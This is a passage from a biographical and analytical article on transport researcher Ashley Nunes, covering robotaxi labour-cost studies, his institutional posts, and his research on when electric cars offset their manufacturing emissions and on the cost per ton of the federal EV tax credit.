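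The oversight cost is harder to judge. The authors had argued in Harvard Business Review that even with very high utilization and lower profits, oversight would have to cost less than the minimum wage allowed. They did not foresee that companies might, as Waymo has, move some of the work abroad, where American minimum wages do not apply.

*Modeling the operational and labor costs of autonomous robotaxi services* (Kaplan, Nurullaeva and Helveston, 2024) is the best independent check on labour costs. The three George Washington University researchers observed robotaxi services in operation, interviewed 27 experts and built cost models for a robotaxi company and a traditional taxi company. They agreed with Nunes and Hernandez that labour remains a significant cost, that utilization and annual mileage matter most, and that the savings from a larger fleet run out fairly quickly. But they found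 robotaxis cheaper to operate than traditional taxis, with 57 to 76 percent fewer frontline jobs.

That is consistent with the earlier study, because a robotaxi can be cheaper than a taxi and still more expensive than a private car. It is harder to reconcile with the estimates in The Economist that ride-hailing costs only $2 to $3 a mile. One likely reason for the difference is that Uber's drivers supply their own cars, while a traditional taxi company, like a robotaxi company, has to pay for its fleet.

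The choice of comparison matters more than any single input. Nunes and Hernandez treated cost parity with car ownership as the condition for widespread adoption, but robotaxis have spread quickly without coming near it. Waymo's trips in California grew by about 15 percent a month during the period Abdelhalim studied. In August 2026 the state's utilities regulator allowed the company to charge fares across 18 counties with 25 million residents, according to Road to Autonomy's *100% of California's Paid Robotaxi Rides Belong to Waymo*. However, this growth is in the taxi market and is little evidence of whether people will give up their cars.

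It also does not answer the question about fairness. *Waymo Comes to San Diego* (2026), a blog post and therefore weak evidence, put Waymo's fares 10 to 27 percent above those of Uber and Lyft. Fares at that level would be well below $7 to $9 a mile, and every robotaxi service was losing money in late 2025. Riders are in effect already getting the subsidy that Nunes and Hernandez called for, but it comes from investors and goes to people who can afford a taxi.

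## Harvard Law School, policy institutes and electric vehicles, 2019 to 2026

Around the time the robotaxi cost studies came out, Nunes joined Harvard Law School as a senior research associate, not a law professor. His doctorate is in engineering psychology, and none of his biographies mentions a law degree.

### The Labor and Worklife Program

His post was in the Labor and Worklife Program, the university's centre for research on work and employment. According to Harvard Law School's *Labor & Worklife Program*, it held conferences on policy for working families, hosted scholars from law, economics, sociology and history, and trained trade union leaders. Harvard started the training in 1942 as a nine-month course at its business school, and the course became part of the new programme at the law school in 2002, according to the Center for Labor and Just Economy's *About CLJE*.

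In 2023 the law school relaunched the programme as the Center for Labor and a Just Economy. The Harvard Crimson reported that the new centre would focus on strengthening worker advocacy and rethinking American labour law. Nunes's papers and biographies use both names for the same affiliation.

He led research projects there, and those he published were mostly about transport technology. The earliest mention of the post is in an undated interview with Transport Energy Strategies. The interview probably dates from 2019 or early 2020, because it also covered the Democratic candidates' views on climate change.

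### Overlapping posts and funders

Nunes held several other jobs alongside this one, and few of them have firm dates.

| Post | Dates on record |
|---|---|
| Senior research associate, Harvard Law School | From about 2019 or early 2020; the law school appointment still appears in 2023–24 |
| Teacher of behavioural economics, Harvard College | During his time at R Street; no dates |
| Policy director for competition, R Street Institute | By 2022; since ended |
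| Director at the Breakthrough Institute | By April 2023; since ended |
| Associate, Harvard economics department | Academic year 2023–24 |

The Breakthrough Institute's biography lists him as a former director of transportation policy, but in *Written Testimony of Ashley Nunes* (2023) he gave his title as Director for Federal Policy, Climate and Energy. Harvard's economics department also listed an appointment at MIT for 2023–24, so he still had a tie to MIT years after his main work had moved elsewhere. No public source seems to document a post for him in 2025 or 2026.

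R Street promotes free markets and "limited, effective government", and asks the public for donations. The Breakthrough Institute, in Berkeley, California, promotes technological solutions to environmental and development problems and is also a non-profit that relies on donors. It is unusual to work for both a centre that supports stronger unions and a think tank that supports limited government.

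At R Street, Nunes studied how automation affects people's economic well-being. In a statement the institute published when he joined, he said artificial intelligence would have "profound implications for how we live, work and think". He added that rigorous analysis would be needed to make sure the public gained from it on balance.

According to R Street's biography of Nunes, the US Department of Defense, the US Department of Transportation and the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, a private research funder, have supported his work. It is unclear which studies they paid for. In a *Witness Disclosure Requirement* (2023) for a congressional hearing on environmental policy, Nunes declared that neither he nor Breakthrough had received federal or foreign government money related to the hearing's subject since January 2020. The two departments therefore probably paid for earlier work or work on other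 subjects.

### When an electric car saves emissions

Nunes wrote his main papers on electric vehicles with Lucas Woodley, then an economics undergraduate at Harvard, and Philip Rossetti, an energy specialist at R Street. The federal government was offering buyers of new electric cars a tax credit of up to $7,500. In *Re-Thinking Procurement Incentives for Electric Vehicles to Achieve Net-Zero Emissions* (2022), the three asked under what conditions buying one reduces emissions. All three gave R Street as an affiliation. Their conclusion that the government was spending its money badly suits R Street's outlook, but readers can check the arithmetic.

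Making an electric car releases more greenhouse gas than making a petrol car, largely because of the battery, but driving it releases less. The team's next paper, Woodley, Rossetti and Nunes (2023), *Targeted electric vehicle procurement incentives facilitate efficient abatement cost outcomes*, puts manufacturing emissions at 13.6 metric tons for a mid-sized electric car and 8 for a petrol one. It puts driving emissions at about 129 grams a mile for the electric car, on the average American electricity supply, and 328 for the petrol car. The electric car therefore saves about 200 grams a mile and has to be driven roughly 28,000 miles to make up the extra 5.6 tons from manufacturing.

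That assumes the household would otherwise have bought a new petrol car. If it would have kept its existing car, no new petrol car would have been made, so the electric car has to make up the whole 13.6 tons, which takes about 68,000 miles.

Nunes and his co-authors used six rounds of a national travel survey, from 1983 to 2017, to convert miles into years. Their estimates imply about 10,300 miles a year for a household's main car and 6,500 for its second.

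| Household's decision | What it would do otherwise | Miles to break even | Years to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buys an electric car as its first car | Buy a new petrol car | 28,069 | 2.73 |
| Replaces its only petrol car | Keep that car | 68,160 | 6.62 |
| Adds an electric car as a second car | Add a new petrol car | 28,069 | 4.32 |
| Replaces its second petrol car | Keep both cars | 68,160 | 10.49 |

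Buyers of new cars keep them for 6.61 years on average. A household that replaces its second car with an electric one is therefore likely to sell the electric car almost four years too early. Nunes told Streetsblog USA (2022) that the subsidies "reward the purchase of electric cars, not the use of electric cars".

An electric car that is resold stays on the road, and its next owner's driving continues to offset the emissions from making it. For this reason, Nunes and his co-authors wanted to redirect some of the subsidy money to buyers of used electric cars. In Harvard Magazine's *Who Should Drive an Electric Vehicle?*, Woodley said these buyers are generally poorer, drive the car for many years as their main vehicle, and are the ones who actually reduce emissions.

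This also limits what the paper can show about subsidies. The study calculated break-even points for four kinds of household, but did not work out how many subsidised buyers fell into each group or what happened to each car after its first sale. It also did not estimate overall emissions, although Harvard Law Today, the law school's news service, stated in a headline that current subsidies fail to reduce them. The Autopian described a later life-cycle study that assumed a saloon car lasts 191,386 miles. On the 2023 paper's figures, an electric car driven that far would save more than 30 tons of emissions if bought in place of a new petrol car.

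In two of the four cases, the calculation also stops counting the old petrol car once the electric car arrives, but the household would often sell it to someone who would drive it. That could make the true saving smaller, or larger if the buyer scraps a dirtier car.

Nobody seems to have published a direct rebuttal of the paper, but Carbon Brief's *Factcheck* argued that similar claims usually overstate the emissions from making batteries and take petrol cars' official fuel economy at face value. Battery emissions could matter a good deal here. If making the electric car released 2.8 tons less, its extra manufacturing emissions would halve and it would break even against a new petrol car at about 14,000 miles. That is close to an earlier estimate of 13,500 miles from Argonne, a US government laboratory, although Woodley and colleagues objected that the Argonne estimate did not compare cars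 of the same size. Even with this lower break-even point, a household replacing its second car would need more than eight years to reach it, so the paper's main conclusion about such households would still hold.

Harvard Gazette (2023) gave a much higher break-even distance of 55,749 miles. This figure comes from a different comparison in the 2023 paper, in which the petrol car lasts 180,000 miles and the electric one may not. The comparison spreads the petrol car's manufacturing emissions over a long life and the electric car's over a short one. It applies only to an electric car that is scrapped early, so 28,069 miles is the fairer figure for most purposes.

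The other important premise is that people drive electric cars less. Researchers disagreed about this when the paper appeared, but later evidence supported Nunes. GW Today's *New Study Finds Electric Vehicles Are Driven Less Than Gas Cars* (2023) reported an analysis of odometer readings from 12.9 million used cars and 11.9 million used SUVs, which found that owners of electric vehicles drove far fewer miles. The readings stop in 2022, and habits may have changed since. Elaine Buckberg, a former chief economist of General Motors now at Harvard, said in Powell (2026), *Record 32% of new vehicle sales to be EVs in 2030*, that early buyers often kept an electric car as a second vehicle for driving around town, while today's owners often drive theirs much like a petrol car. If that is right, more buyers now belong in the first two rows of the table, and the environmental case against subsidising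 them is weaker.

### The cost of each ton

An electric car can reduce emissions and still be an expensive way to do it. In the 2023 paper, Woodley and colleagues divided the $7,500 credit by the emissions that a subsidised car avoids. They put the first owner's driving at 41,000 to 75,000 miles over 6.61 years. At 75,000 miles, the car avoids about 9.4 tons, and the government pays $801 per ton. At 41,000 miles, the same calculation gives about $2,900 per ton.

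They compared the result with a benchmark of $50 a ton, from a survey of climate policies by the economists Kenneth Gillingham and James Stock. In that survey, petrol taxes cost $18 to $47 a ton, and even help with insulating homes, one of the most expensive options, cost about $350 a ton.

Woodley and colleagues also counted the extra cost that buyers bear, which raised their estimate to at least $1,368 a ton. This figure is less reliable because they treated both cars as worthless after six years. With resale value included, the paper puts the difference in ownership costs at $6,453, which works out at about $690 a ton. That is still nearly fourteen times the benchmark, so the credit looks very expensive.

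Cleaner electricity would not help much. To bring the cost down to $50 a ton, an electric car would have to cover 244,437 miles in six years on the current electricity supply, and 224,583 even if generating the power produced no emissions. The price of the car matters more. In the paper's calculations, the electric model costs $36,620 and the petrol one $23,645, and the two would cost the same to own over six years if the price gap were $1,173.

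Nunes and his co-authors proposed subsidising vehicles that cover long distances, above all taxis. Using the earlier robotaxi research, they estimated that a taxi drives 450,000 miles in five years. Over that distance an electric one would save about 84 tons before any battery replacement, nine times as much as the private car. The Breakthrough Institute's *How to Make EV Subsidies Work* stressed that the findings did not make all subsidies a bad idea. The researchers also wanted refunds instead of tax credits, because people on low incomes often owe too little tax to use a credit in full.

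In the paper's model, an electric car driven 90,000 miles a year is nearly $23,000 cheaper to own over six years than a petrol one. A driver who would save that much shouldn't need the proposed subsidy. The most likely justification is that taxi drivers cannot raise the purchase price, but a loan would deal with that more cheaply than a grant.

The model also leaves out the effect of subsidies on future prices. Early buyers help manufacturers expand production and cut costs, which can reduce emissions from unsubsidised cars too. Woodley and colleagues omitted this effect deliberately, arguing that supporting producers encourages innovation more efficiently than supporting buyers. But their $801 figure counts only the credit's effect through the cars it helped people buy, so it may be a poor guide to the value of subsidising a young technology.

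### The credit's reform and repeal

Congress revised the credit later in 2022, in the Inflation Reduction Act. The act let buyers take the $7,500 off the price at the dealership and added a credit of up to $4,000 for used electric cars. Woodley told the Harvard Gazette that he was pleased to see some of the team's recommendations reflected, but would not be "so arrogant as to assume it was because of our work".

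Nunes welcomed both changes in an interview with Harvard Law Today after his testimony to Congress in April 2023, though he doubted that the used-car credit would reach many poor households. The credit applied to cars costing less than $25,000 and could bring the price down to about $21,000, but poor buyers spent a little over $13,000 on average. He also objected to the rules on where battery minerals came from, which he thought made the law more about energy security than climate. He argued that "the role of government should not be to sell us an electric car", but to find the cheapest way of cutting emissions. For Nunes, who had sold his own car in 2012, that also meant more reliable public transport.

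The One Big Beautiful Bill Act of 2025 withdrew federal support for electric car purchases, batteries and chargers, as Buckberg, Cole and Stock (2026) explained in *Simulating Impacts of Proposed Trump Policy Changes on Electric Vehicle Adoption*. The purchase credits ended on 30 September 2025. Stock is the economist whose benchmark Nunes's team had used, and he had also advised Woodley's undergraduate thesis.

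Buckberg and colleagues forecast that electric cars will make up 32 percent of new car sales in 2030, up from 8 percent in 2025. Without the administration's changes to taxes and regulation, the share might have reached 48 percent. The loss of the purchase credit accounts for 6.2 points of the difference and saves the government $169.2 billion over ten years.

These figures support Nunes's complaint that much of the money went to people who would have bought an electric car anyway. If restoring the credit would lift the share from 32 to about 38 percent, roughly five in six buyers in 2030 would not have needed it. If every buyer claimed the full $7,500, each additional electric car would cost the government about $45,000, six times the amount assumed in the 2023 paper. But the credit did change some people's decisions, and sales may be able to grow without it partly because earlier subsidies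 helped bring costs down.

Fuel prices have also changed since the study. In PolitiFact's review of the administration's electric vehicle policy, one analyst said higher petrol prices caused by the Iran war were increasing sales of these cars. In the 2023 model, though, petrol would have to rise from $3.19 to about $7.50 a gallon before an average driver saved money over six years by choosing an electric car. Cheaper batteries are a more plausible way to close the cost gap, and Buckberg expects them to give cars a longer range without raising their price.

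Congress ended the blanket subsidy that Nunes had criticised, but it did not move the money to taxis or other heavily used cars. It also abolished the discount at the dealership and the credit for used electric cars, the two parts of the 2022 law that he had welcomed.
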